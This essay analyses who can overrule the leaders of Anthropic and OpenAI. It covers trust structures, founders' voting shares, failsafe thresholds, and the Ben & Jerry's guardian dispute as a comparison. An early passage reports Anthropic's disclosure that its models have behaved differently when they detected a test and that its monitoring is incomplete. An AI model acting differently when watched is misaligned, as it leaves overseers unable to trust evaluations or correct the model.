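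AI also creates unintended secrecy, because even an honest chief executive can't disclose a failure that nobody in the company has noticed. According to Gadinis, Anthropic warns investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of them, and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code.

Secrecy makes the other charges hard to settle. An outsider who can't read the trustees' agreements or learn how they voted can't tell whether the trustees are powerless or have had no reason to act. The secrecy therefore doesn't show that leaders have captured the trustees, as critics sometimes claim, or that all is well, as defenders sometimes claim.

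### Whether shareholders would do any better

Defenders of controlled ownership can reasonably reply that shareholders with the power to remove an AI company's leaders would use it to get more profit, not more safety. *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025) supports this reply. Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, writes that large investment funds press managers to deliver returns immediately or be replaced. He adds that shareholders often keep their profits from very harmful products, such as tobacco, asbestos and opioids, because the companies never pay for all the damage. On this account, Anthropic's shareholders would be more likely to dismiss Amodei for testing a model too long than for testing it too little. OpenAI's investors, after all, pushed for Altman's return in 2023.

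The reply is usually right about what shareholders want, but it leaves out cases where the same decision serves both profit and safety. Investors have good reason to remove a chief executive who deceives the board or hides a serious failure, and so does anyone worried about AI risk. A company that takes away investors' votes loses this protection unless its trustees provide it, so the reply works only if the trustees are independent. Shareholders' greed also doesn't justify telling the public less, so the reply doesn't answer objections to secrecy.

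The reply also doesn't show that founders should have the votes instead. Anthropic's founders are large shareholders, and until they give most of their shares away, they have much the same financial reasons as other investors to prefer an early release. The defenders' reasoning is a much better argument for giving the votes to trustees with no shares. But somebody has to be able to correct the trustees if they go wrong. If the founders' votes count towards the failsafe, the founders can help end the Trust that oversees them, and if those votes don't count, outside investors may be able to end it for profit.

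Several critics conclude from this that the decisive check has to come from the law. Strine compares a market without firm rules to a badly refereed football match, in which even the cleanest players are committing fouls by the second half. He warns against simply trusting the people who develop a new technology. Bebchuk and Tallarita go further, arguing that faith in well-meaning leaders delays the laws that would protect people. That is plausible for AI, since a legislator who believes that Anthropic's trustees have the matter under control may feel less urgency about regulating AI. But this is a claim about what legislators think, and neither the voting rules nor the trustees' record can confirm it.

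## The case that mission guardians can defeat their own mission

In May 2026, Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard Law School, argued that mission guardians who answer to nobody can hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what the guardians wanted. They call this outcome "double trouble", and they named the risk of it after Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company where they think it first happened. Most critics of controlled ownership instead fear that guardians won't stand up to investors, which is what its defenders want them to do.

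Shareholders can vote out ordinary directors but not guardians. Guardians also aren't paid in shares, which would give them a reason to care about results. In the earlier formula for when a controlling group gains by harming its company, a guardian with no shares has *e* = 0, so any private benefit is enough for the guardian to gain, including the satisfaction of taking a public stand. Defenders of Anthropic's trustees regard the lack of a financial stake as the trustees' main qualification, but on this view it also makes them dangerous.

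The formula covers only the harm to investors. Guardians also harm their own mission when they misjudge how owners, staff or governments will respond. Ben & Jerry's is the most complete example.

### A board that could object but not manage

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to promote progressive causes. They kept control through special voting shares after the company went public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever, a large consumer goods group, bought the company in 2000 and agreed to a board it would not control in order to get the deal.

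Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats, and independent directors held the other nine. These directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could remove one. They had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and they could block uses of the trademark that they reasonably thought inconsistent with the brand. Unilever kept control of finances and operations and chose the chief executive, so everyone who might carry out the directors' wishes ultimately worked for Unilever.

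For about twenty years the two sides argued in private. In 2008, by the board's account, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory after the directors objected. The directors considered suing at times. Fried and Reiter accept that the arrangement worked well enough in this period. A defender could make the stronger claim that a few people with no shares had real influence over a multinational for two decades.

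### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the late 1980s, both in Israel and in territories beyond its 1967 borders. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to stop sales in those territories. In July 2020 the board told management to plan to end distribution in Israeli settlements there.

On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board publicly disowned that promise. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law forbids companies from refusing sales based on location, so Ben & Jerry's could leave the territories only by leaving Israel altogether.

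Most of the anger fell on Unilever. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of the company's shares. Seven Republican senators asked Unilever to reverse the decision. Customers filed two class actions in Israel, the country's competition authority opened an investigation, and Zinger sued in the United States.

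Unilever settled with Zinger in June 2022 by making him the owner of the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand, but not the English one, in Israel and the territories. His license had been about to run out, but he could now sell the ice cream there for as long as he liked. The sales that the directors had tried to stop were therefore more secure than before.

The directors sued Unilever the next month and settled in December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million each for human rights and humanitarian groups, and under a 2023 amendment it also promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers. On paper, the directors had won at least $25 million for causes they cared about, which is evidence against the claim that they achieved only the opposite of what they wanted. But the two sides soon disagreed about the money. In March 2024 an arbitrator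 found that Unilever had acted reasonably in rejecting the groups the board's chair had picked, and in November the directors sued again. They also accused Unilever of censoring the company's political statements, which Unilever denied.

Meanwhile, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a separate listed company, Magnum, in December 2025. As part of the spin-off, Magnum set a nine-year term limit for Ben & Jerry's independent directors that counted years already served. The limit disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, and by late January 2026 none was left.

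*Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth. He ruled that the directors could not sue on the company's behalf but could challenge the new rules on who may serve. Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*, reports that the company added three independent directors that month, with experience in fields such as civil rights and environmental justice. Cohen was still campaigning against Magnum in December, and Brady (2026), in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns*, describes the chief executive's awkward position.

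### What the dispute cost Unilever

Fried and Reiter write that Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion in a very short period around the announcement, and that Unilever released disappointing financial results at about the same time. Their source for the fall is a news report of 22 July 2021, three days after the announcement, whose headline attributed a 6% drop to rising commodity prices squeezing Unilever's profit margins. Unilever was worth about $150 billion before the fall, so a 6% drop is about $9 billion, nearly the whole loss, and the results probably explain most of it.

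*Harvard Law* (Gioino, 2026), a Fortune article that includes an interview with Fried, puts the fall higher, at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. It also says that the shares fell by more than a fifth in six months, which would be over $30 billion. Neither figure separates the effect of the dispute from that of other events at Unilever. In January 2022, for example, investors reacted badly to news of its failed bid for the consumer health business of GSK, a drug company.

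The pension funds' sales explain little. Gioino reports that states sold almost $1 billion of holdings, which is less than 1% of Unilever's value, and other investors bought the shares. The chief executive's departure is also weak evidence. When he announced it in September 2022, Reuters mentioned the GSK bid and the arrival of an activist investor in its headline, but not ice cream. That investor, Nelson Peltz, had urged the chief executive to end the boycott, but Peltz's fund looks for underperforming companies in general.

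Unilever clearly paid legal fees and settlements over the dispute, lost some customers, and used a great deal of its managers' time. Nobody has shown that the dispute cost shareholders billions. A proper estimate would compare the change in Unilever's share price between the announcement and the results with the change at similar companies.

### Too much power or too little

Fried and Reiter call the Ben & Jerry's directors "fully insulated" because investors had no failsafe to end the arrangement. But Magnum removed several of them by changing the bylaws. Fried and Reiter respond in a footnote that the change faces a legal challenge, and that for more than four years everyone behaved as if nobody could remove the directors. That reasonably explains the harm to Unilever, but it doesn't explain why the directors failed by their own standards.

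One explanation is that the directors had too little power. The judge described the board's powers as "limited and outlined exhaustively" (quoted in Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). The directors could start a public fight over the licence, but Unilever controlled the staff, the money and the lawyers, so it could give Zinger what he wanted. If this is why they failed, a company that cares about its mission should give its guardians more power, and a failsafe would reduce it.

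van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, draws a lesson much like this. Van den Hoek found that the independent directors' hold on their seats had been "surprisingly resilient" in preserving the mission, and had worked far better than contractual promises. Magnum's term limit came a few months later and weakens that finding. But van den Hoek also argued that the founders had sealed the company's fate in 2000, when they sold it and gave up ownership.

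The OpenAI case counts against this explanation. The nonprofit's directors had full legal control in November 2023, but they had to take Sam Altman back because nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's boards each made a dramatic decision that other people could undo. Fried and Reiter suggest that the Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power or cared more about taking a stand than succeeding.

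### What a failsafe buys and what it costs

Fried and Reiter think a company that installs guardians should let a large majority of investors dismiss them. They expect investors to use this power rarely, because guardians who know they can be dismissed will avoid provoking investors. Fried told Gioino that guardians could still push a company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far".

Fried and Reiter admit that guardians are more likely to do too little if investors can dismiss them. But they argue that investors probably wouldn't dismiss guardians when humanity was really in danger, since most investors wouldn't want a catastrophe and the rest might fear public anger or government action.

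The reply works only if investors can recognise the danger. Suppose a guardian's decision would cost investors *L*, and dismissing the guardian would cost them *K*, counting effort, bad publicity and the risk of new regulation. Investors will use the failsafe when *L* is greater than *K*, so guardians can refuse a project without being dismissed only if it is worth less than *K* to investors. *K* is large when everyone can see the danger, but it may be small when the evidence is a confidential test result or experts disagree about it. A failsafe therefore weakens guardians most when they know something that investors don't, which is also when outsiders most need them.

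The larger the majority the failsafe requires, the fewer votes it takes to protect the guardians. If it requires a fraction *q* of the votes, holders of more than 1 − *q* can block it. At 90%, for instance, a little over 10% of the votes is enough. A high threshold protects foolish guardians just as well as those who are right but unpopular.

Still, the case for some way of removing guardians is strong. They choose their own successors, and nobody can know who will hold the seats in twenty years. In 2000 the independent directors were people who had already served quietly on the Ben & Jerry's board, and no one at Unilever would have expected a fight over the West Bank. A court or a regulator, rather than investors, could hold the power to remove guardians, and neither would profit from an early release. But Fried and Reiter doubt that regulators would have the will or means to supervise guardians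 well.

### When rivals take up what a company refuses

Even wise guardians may achieve little if only one or two companies have them. Fried and Reiter expect competitors to rush into any profitable business that a guarded company turns down. The guarded company's engineers can also take an abandoned project to another company or to one they start themselves. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both founded companies after leaving OpenAI, and, as Gioino notes, neither gave theirs a guardian structure.

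Suppose a project would do harm *H* to the public, and rivals would take up a fraction *r* of it if one company refused. The refusal would prevent only (1 − *r*)*H*, while the company's investors would bear the whole loss. If *r* is 0.9, the refusal prevents only a tenth of the harm. A failsafe that restrains the guardians then seems to sacrifice less public protection than it would if rivals stayed out.

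But *r* varies widely between decisions. It may be close to 1 for a product that three competitors are about to release. It is close to 0 when the danger comes from a company's own carelessness, such as poor security around its models, because competitors don't recreate that danger when the company fixes it. A refusal can also gain time even if rivals eventually catch up, and a few months may be enough to fix a vulnerability. Guardians are probably most useful in decisions about a company's own safeguards, which also cost investors less and are less likely to provoke them.

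### How far three cases can carry the argument

Fried and Reiter found only three companies that have ever combined investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit, and they count two of them as failures. They reasonably exclude Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling bodies depend on the companies' profits, but that leaves very little evidence. Even if each such company had only a one-in-five chance of failing, there would be about a one-in-ten chance that at least two out of three would fail.

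Anthropic, the third company, has had no public meltdown, but its short history doesn't show that a failsafe works. Fried and Reiter list several possible reasons for the lack of a meltdown, including the company's youth and the people in charge, and say they don't know which is right. They are still confident that the failsafe makes a meltdown much less likely, which is plausible given the incentives.

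The comparison with ice cream shows how a vague mission can come to include a cause absent from its original wording, and how the choice of successors can change a board. But it is a poor guide to how much interference by guardians is worth tolerating. If guardians wrongly stop the sale of ice cream, investors lose money, and if they wrongly allow it, the harm is limited. With a dangerous AI model, the second mistake could be far worse than the first. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that AI could threaten humanity, and they don't claim to know whether OpenAI's insulated guardians are good for society. Their advice is most persuasive as advice to investors.

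Fried also disclosed that he had given expert evidence in a confidential arbitration linked to a dispute the paper covers. The disclosure doesn't identify the dispute or the side that called him. The paper's language is often closer to Unilever's than to the directors'. For example, it calls the 2021 announcement an "Israel boycott", while Reuters describes a decision to stop selling in the West Bank. This is a reason for caution about the paper's judgements of motives. Its account of the main events is easier to trust, because Fried and Reiter cite court filings from both sides.

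A more serious difficulty is that Anthropic has changed since their paper of 3 May 2026, which came out before the company disclosed the founders' share. They noted that founders willing to give up profit could make the failsafe harder for other investors to use, but expected this obstacle to shrink as Anthropic sold more shares. The founders' stake did shrink, but their new votes may have made the obstacle larger. If those votes count towards the failsafe, the trustees have less reason to fear investors and more reason to avoid decisions that the founders dislike.

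## Who can overrule Anthropic's leaders

Only Anthropic's board can dismiss the chief executive, and the Trust elects four of its seven directors. The founders have most of the shareholder votes, but shareholders elect only the other three directors. The Trust's four directors can therefore outvote the rest of the board on who runs the company. However, employees can sometimes decide who holds one of those four seats, and a large enough majority of shareholders can end the Trust.

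### The five classes of shares

Anthropic has had five classes of common stock since its listing. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of the prospectus filed two days before trading began, describes the rights of each class.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One a share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
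| N | Mainly strategic partners | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F (one share) | The founders' company | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

In the general vote, shareholders decide matters such as mergers, charter changes and the election of the three directors the Trust doesn't choose. Popular AI warns against adding the Trust's power to the founders' as if both were percentages of one vote, because the Trust chooses most of the board but has no say in the general vote, while the founders have the reverse.

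Neither the Trust nor the founders can sell the company or change its charter without the other, because the Trust's four directors can block either move on the board and the founders can block it in the general vote. Outside investors can't block anything if the founders are united. Investors who bought $93.5 billion of shares in the listing probably hold 3% to 5% of the general vote, and they would lose even if every other Class A holder joined them.

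Class N shares don't threaten this balance either. Some become Class A shares when sold, which adds new votes, but the founders' share then gains votes too. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the listing price, into its own Public Benefit Fund. These shares carry no votes, so whoever runs the fund cannot use them to swing an election.

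### How many votes the founders' share carries

Anthropic sets the founders' share at 50.1% of the total votes, which leaves 49.9% for Class A shares. The founders' share therefore carries about 1,004 votes for every 1,000 Class A votes (50.1/49.9 ≈ 1.004).

The ratio stays the same however many shares Anthropic issues. By its own count, Anthropic sold 1,103,351,354 new Class A shares in the listing. Those shares gave their buyers one vote each and gave the founders' share about 1,107.8 million votes, 4.4 million more than the buyers got. Anthropic's founders can raise any amount by selling new shares without losing any control, whereas founders of most companies lose some each time they do so.

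The same formula protects the founders from their own board. A board can sometimes weaken a large shareholder by issuing new shares to a friendlier one. But if the Trust's directors at Anthropic issued a billion Class A shares to an ally, the founders would still have 50.1% of the votes.

The founders also vote their own Class A shares, about 240 million each, so their total is above 50.1% for now. Lichtenberg notes that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the founders' share of the vote. The figures below assume about 16.9 billion total shares, in line with his estimates.

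| | Shares the seven own | Value at $83 | Part of the company | Part of the general vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.68 billion | $139 billion | 10% | At least 55% |
| After giving away 80%, as pledged | 336 million | $28 billion | 2% | About 51% |
| After giving away 98% | 34 million | $2.8 billion | 0.2% | Just over 50% |

The voting figures are approximate because Class N shares don't vote, so the founders hold a somewhat larger fraction of Class A than of the whole company. Across the three rows, their power barely changes, but their exposure to a mistake falls sharply.

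The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its existing shareholders to approve this arrangement. Their consent is some evidence that they thought it acceptable, though they also had the prospect of a very profitable listing when they voted. Later shareholders may disagree, but they cannot undo the arrangement without the founders' support.

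### How seven people cast one vote

The founders' share belongs to a limited liability company made up of Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and five colleagues: Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. The seven decide by majority how to vote that share. Dario Amodei has one vote, and he and his sister need two more founders for a majority, so he has less power over Anthropic than Mark Zuckerberg has over Meta.

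If no majority of the founders can agree, the votes of the founders' share are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 70% of Class A votes are against a merger and 30% are for it, the founders' share is also split 70 to 30 against, and the merger fails by that margin. Class A holders in effect decide the matter, though the founders' own Class A shares carry at least a tenth of the Class A votes.

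Deadlock should be rare at first, because seven people who all vote yes or no must produce a majority. They can deadlock only if somebody abstains or is absent, or if there are more than two options. Deadlock becomes more likely when the number of founders is even. With six, a three-three split would give the decision to Class A.

The founders' share of the vote ends only when fewer than three of the seven are left, so a group of three could still use it, and two of them would be a majority. Those two could one day direct 50.1% of the general vote while owning about 0.6% of Anthropic between them, if they had given away 80% of their shares. The argument for trusting seven colleagues who check one another is much weaker when applied to two people.

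The founders can also name successors. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that each founder may draw up a ranked list and that the names are confidential, so investors can't find out who might take a founder's place. Lichtenberg says the end date depends on the seven founders themselves. If that is right, successors could not prolong the share once the founders had gone.

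Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since it began in January 2021, and the company called him a co-founder as recently as 14 October 2026. But he is not a member of the group, whose membership depends on a legal document. According to Dina, an Anthropic spokesperson said it was "still fair" to call him a co-founder, but the prospectus leaves him out whenever it uses the word. Class E shares go to employees other than the co-founders, so Mann presumably votes with the staff. It is not known why he has no say over the founders' share.

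### The trustees

Five people can serve as trustees, and four were serving by late October. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Ben Bernanke; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

The trustees elect their own successors. Each serves for one year at a time, according to loops, who quotes Anthropic's 2023 account. The short terms matter because nobody outside the Trust can ordinarily remove a trustee. The other trustees can replace someone they have lost confidence in within a year, whether for negligence or for being the only one willing to confront the founders. Three trustees who agree can also remake the Trust's whole membership in that time.

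The trustees don't answer to the people affected by Anthropic's decisions. Users, employees and people an AI model might harm can't vote on who becomes a trustee, so they have to rely on the trustees' judgement.

The prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. The four trustees come from global health, economics, national security and physics, which supports his view. They could still learn what they need, and a former central banker may be better than an AI researcher at judging whether executives are hiding something. But they will depend on others to tell them when a model is dangerous.

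Apart from choosing directors, trustees have the right to some information. Under the charter in force shortly before the listing, Anthropic had to notify them before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and before most of its shares changed hands. loops suggests that this gives the Trust time to act through its directors. Notice doesn't give trustees a veto, so a trustee who objects has to persuade at least four directors, or replace directors who won't listen, before the company goes ahead. The exception is one type of risk assessment, which the trustees themselves must approve under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

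When Anthropic was private, the Trust's power grew in stages from one seat of five to four of seven. Ordinary shareholders elected both Amodeis, and holders of preferred shares, the class that investors usually buy in a private company, elected Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. loops explains that an older version of the charter required either the investors' director or 61% of the board to approve certain decisions, and that the list of those decisions was secret. Four of seven directors is only 57%, so the Trust's directors could not have made those decisions alone.

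That rule was gone from the charter by September 2026. At the listing, Razavi's seat joined the Amodeis' among those filled by the general vote, which the founders control. The Trust kept the same number of seats and no longer faced a director whom investors alone could choose. But it now faced much more powerful founders and a new limit on one of its own seats.

### The seat that employees can decide

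A special rule applies to one of the Trust's four directors, whom 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, calls the "designated" director. If the board's nominating committee refuses to approve the Trust's choice for this seat, or its decision to remove the director without cause, the company's employees vote on the matter. Removal without cause means removal with no allegation of misconduct, so the rule would cover a removal over a simple disagreement about safety.

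Anthropic created Class E shares for limited votes by employees, and this appears to be one of those votes. The founders get no Class E shares, but they can influence whether the vote takes place because one of them, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Nasdaq ordinarily requires companies to leave nominations to independent directors. Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's power over the board makes it a controlled company, and this exemption allows a founder to sit on the committee that can challenge the Trust.

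The rule covers only one of the board's seven seats, but the Trust has a majority of only one. Suppose the trustees want their directors to dismiss Dario Amodei, and the designated director refuses. The trustees can try to replace that director, but if the committee objects and the employees support the objection, the director stays. The Trust then has only three reliable votes out of seven.

The founders and employees would have much less power if the designated director agreed with the trustees. They can't remove any director the Trust wants to keep, and they can reject the Trust's candidates for the designated seat but can't install their own. If they rejected every candidate, the seat would stay empty and the board could split three to three.

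The committee is a weak point for the founders because Delaware boards normally appoint their own committees by majority vote. Unless Anthropic's rules say otherwise, four united Trust directors could replace the committee's members before it could refuse anything. They would lose that option once the designated director changed sides, so trustees who expect a conflict have a strong reason to fill the seat early with someone they trust.

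This is probably the basis for Mowshowitz's claim that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The claim is correct for the designated seat but too broad for the whole structure. It could also be based on the failsafe, if employees added their Class A votes to the founders'. But at a threshold of 85%, employees would need to own roughly 60% of all Class A shares, even if the founders voted all of theirs. That is very unlikely with so many outside investors.

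There is a good argument for giving employees this vote. A failsafe that relies on investors works badly when the trustees know about a danger that investors can't see. Employees are more likely to know about it, and many joined Anthropic because they cared about safety. They might side with the trustees, and the founders would then lose in front of their own staff. But employees also own shares and work for the executives whose future might be at stake. Their vote would probably depend on how much the trustees could tell them.

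### Who can change or end the Trust

In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend the Trust. The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board. Finally, a supermajority of shareholders could impose a change without the trustees' agreement, a failsafe that Fortune (2026) calls a kill switch.

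The trustees now elect most of the board, so under those terms they can no longer amend the Trust with the directors alone. They can still amend it jointly with the shareholders. If the shareholders' part requires only an ordinary majority of the general vote, the founders can supply it themselves, and they and the trustees could then rewrite the Trust's rules against the wishes of every other investor. This would be harmless if the trustees were independent, but if they had been captured, no shareholder outside the founders' group could prevent it.

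The size of the supermajority needed for the failsafe is less certain. The Financial Times reported that it is 85% of the voting power. A 2024 post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found the same figure in the charter Anthropic had as a private company, which excluded the Trust's share and non-voting preferred shares from the count. That charter also allowed separate approvals from the founders and two groups of preferred shareholders in place of the 85% vote.

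But the charter may have been describing something other than the failsafe. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* raises the possibility that the failsafe is in the Trust's own agreement, and loops came to the same view in October 2026. At the time, the charter allowed the Trust's share to be converted into an ordinary one, but only with the Trust's consent. A failsafe against the trustees could not depend on their consent, so it had to be elsewhere. The 85% is therefore best treated as a reported figure, and it is unclear whether the founders' new votes count towards it.

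If they do count, the founders can easily block the failsafe, because just over 15% of the votes is enough to stop it. Outside investors could never use it alone, since all Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the votes. With the founders in favour, the failsafe would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of Class A votes. The founders own at least a tenth of Class A, so they would need about two thirds of the remaining Class A votes.

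The founders' advantage depends heavily on the size of the majority required. At 75% they would need only half of Class A, and at 90% they would need four fifths. The designers wanted the required majority to rise as the technology became more powerful, which would make it harder for anyone, including the founders, to end the Trust.

Winning over two thirds of the other shareholders would be hard. The private-era charter measured its 85% against all outstanding votes, and on that basis a shareholder who doesn't vote counts as a no. If the holders of a fifth of Class A didn't vote, the founders would need about 87% of the Class A votes cast. Investors would have to be nearly unanimous, as they might be if the dismissal of a popular chief executive had sent the share price down.

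The founders would be less secure if their special votes didn't count. Ending the Trust would then take 85% of Class A, so anyone with more than 15% could block it. The founders' own Class A shares are close to 15% of the class, and exceed it if a little over a third of Anthropic's shares are Class N. As the founders give shares away, this protection shrinks, and outside investors could eventually end the Trust over their objections.

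Whether or not the founders' votes count, the failsafe has changed since the Trust began. It was meant to let investors protect themselves from the trustees. If the founders' votes count, it would mainly become a tool for the founders to use against the trustees, though they could use it only with wide support. If those votes are excluded, the failsafe would keep its original purpose, but it would also let investors remove the trustees, whose job is to resist them.

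### Who can dismiss the chief executive

The Trust's four directors can dismiss Dario Amodei at any time by voting together, without the approval of the founders, employees or shareholders. The trustees can't dismiss him themselves, but they can replace directors who refuse to, subject to the rule about the designated seat. On paper, this power is simpler to use than most accounts of the founders' 50.1% suggest.

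Dismissing Amodei would take the votes of four directors. The seat that Jay Kreps gave up in May was still empty in late October, 凤凰网 reported, and with three directors on each side, a vote to dismiss Amodei would fail. The private-era charter barred the chief executive from breaking a tie when he had a conflict of interest, but he wouldn't have needed to, because a tied motion fails.

A vacancy can also stop a board from meeting. Delaware's default rule requires a majority based on all the seats, so a seven-seat board needs four directors present. If one seat were vacant, the three directors elected in the general vote could stay away, and the Trust's three could not act. The trustees could fix this by filling the seat, unless it was the designated one and the committee and employees kept refusing the trustees' candidates.

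The other founders have less power over Amodei than their votes suggest. Any four of them can use the founders' share to remove him from the board, because his seat depends on the general vote, but he would still be chief executive. To dismiss him from that job, their three directors would need the support of one of the Trust's directors. The founders and the Trust could easily remove him together, and the Trust could remove him even if the founders still had confidence in him.

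Outside investors cannot realistically dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. If the founders were deadlocked, Class A holders could elect three directors, but those three would need a fourth vote from the Trust's side to dismiss him. An investor who wants a new chief executive has to convince the trustees or their directors, who have no duty to prefer the choice that raises the share price.

The founders might try to defend Amodei by changing the company's bylaws, its internal rules. Delaware law lets shareholders amend bylaws by majority vote unless the company has set a higher requirement, and bylaws can require more than a bare majority of directors for a particular decision. If nothing in Anthropic's charter prevented it, the founders could require five board votes to dismiss a chief executive, and the Trust has only four. Magnum did something similar at Ben & Jerry's, where it used new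 bylaws to disqualify directors. A carefully written charter would prevent this, and the Trust's lawyers had good reason to write one.

The Trust can act faster than shareholders. Four directors can dismiss a chief executive in an afternoon, while a listed company usually needs weeks to call a shareholder meeting, send out the required documents and collect votes. The failsafe would be too slow for the founders to prevent a dismissal, but they could use it afterwards to end the Trust, elect a new board and bring Amodei back, if about 70% of Class A holders agreed and the founders' votes counted.

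During those weeks the new chief executive would have to keep the company running. The founders and the engineers loyal to them could resign, and share-class rules cannot make people stay. OpenAI's directors gave in to that kind of pressure in four days, before any shareholder vote. Support from trustees whom neither investors nor staff can quickly replace might help Anthropic's directors hold out longer. The directors would need to give employees a convincing reason for the dismissal.

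When the founders' share ends, Class A holders will elect the three directors outside the Trust's control, and the board will divide into three groups of similar size that serve for three years each, as KSL reports. Ordinary investors will then have a small say in Anthropic's leadership. The Trust will have four of the seven seats with no founders' majority to oppose it, and its power over the chief executive will be at its greatest.

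Even if the Trust also lost its share, the board's staggered terms would keep a hostile buyer from controlling the board for about a year. The buyer would have to win at least two annual elections, because the directors elected in any one year would not make up a majority. Anthropic says its directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose, but those provisions leave directors so much discretion that they would do little to stop a new board with different priorities.

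## Who can overrule OpenAI's leaders

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC and can replace any of them at any time. Formally, this gives it firmer control of OpenAI than the Trust has of Anthropic. But according to the latest announcements, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, including Sam Altman, the chief executive whom both boards are supposed to oversee.

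### How regulators kept the nonprofit in charge

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its directors soon decided that donations would not cover the research they wanted, and in 2019 they moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary, which capped investors' profits at a multiple of their investment. Fried and Reiter recount that OpenAI warned investors it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

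In December 2024, a year after the failed attempt to dismiss Altman, OpenAI announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control. The business would become a public benefit corporation with no cap on profits. The nonprofit would own a minority of the shares and run charitable projects in health care, education and science. Fried and Reiter think the plan came partly from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that had made new funding conditional on removing the cap. SoftBank's condition explains why OpenAI planned to remove the cap, but the nonprofit could have kept control of an uncapped business, as it later did.

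A charity's directors cannot give up control of its main asset on their own. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state. Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, opened a review in October 2024, when the plan was first reported, and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank to examine it.

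OpenAI gave up its plan to end nonprofit control in May 2025. In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit's board had made the decision after "serious deliberation", consultation with civic leaders and engagement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Both sides had reason to claim credit, but Delaware's account is easier to believe because OpenAI could hardly have gone ahead if the two offices had objected.

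Not For Private Gain, a coalition of lawyers and other advocates who opposed the restructuring, pointed out that under the May version, the new company's directors would have no overriding duty to the mission unless OpenAI wrote one into the charter. The attorneys general had obtained 20 concessions by 28 October 2025, when OpenAI completed the recapitalisation, which exchanged everyone's old interests for ordinary shares. One was a duty to put the mission first, but only in decisions about safety and security.

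OpenAI's leaders tried to get rid of their mission guardian, which fits poorly with the view that leaders set up such guardians to protect themselves. However, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. So the leaders had already seen that a controlling nonprofit could be useful to them before the attorneys general prevailed.

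### What the Foundation can do

The Foundation controls OpenAI through its Class N shares, which are different from Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares. Holding even one gives the Foundation most of the votes for directors, so it could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board. It can lose the Class N shares only if its own directors decide to give them up.

Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or a material part of its assets, amend its governance guidelines, or issue more Class N shares. It needs the same approval to create new shares that vote on directors, with some exceptions, and to change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Foundation's special rights. The Foundation could therefore probably block bylaws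 like those Magnum used against the directors of Ben & Jerry's.

These vetoes let the Foundation block decisions but not make them. If it wanted the company to spend more on safety research, for example, it would have to persuade the company's directors or replace them.

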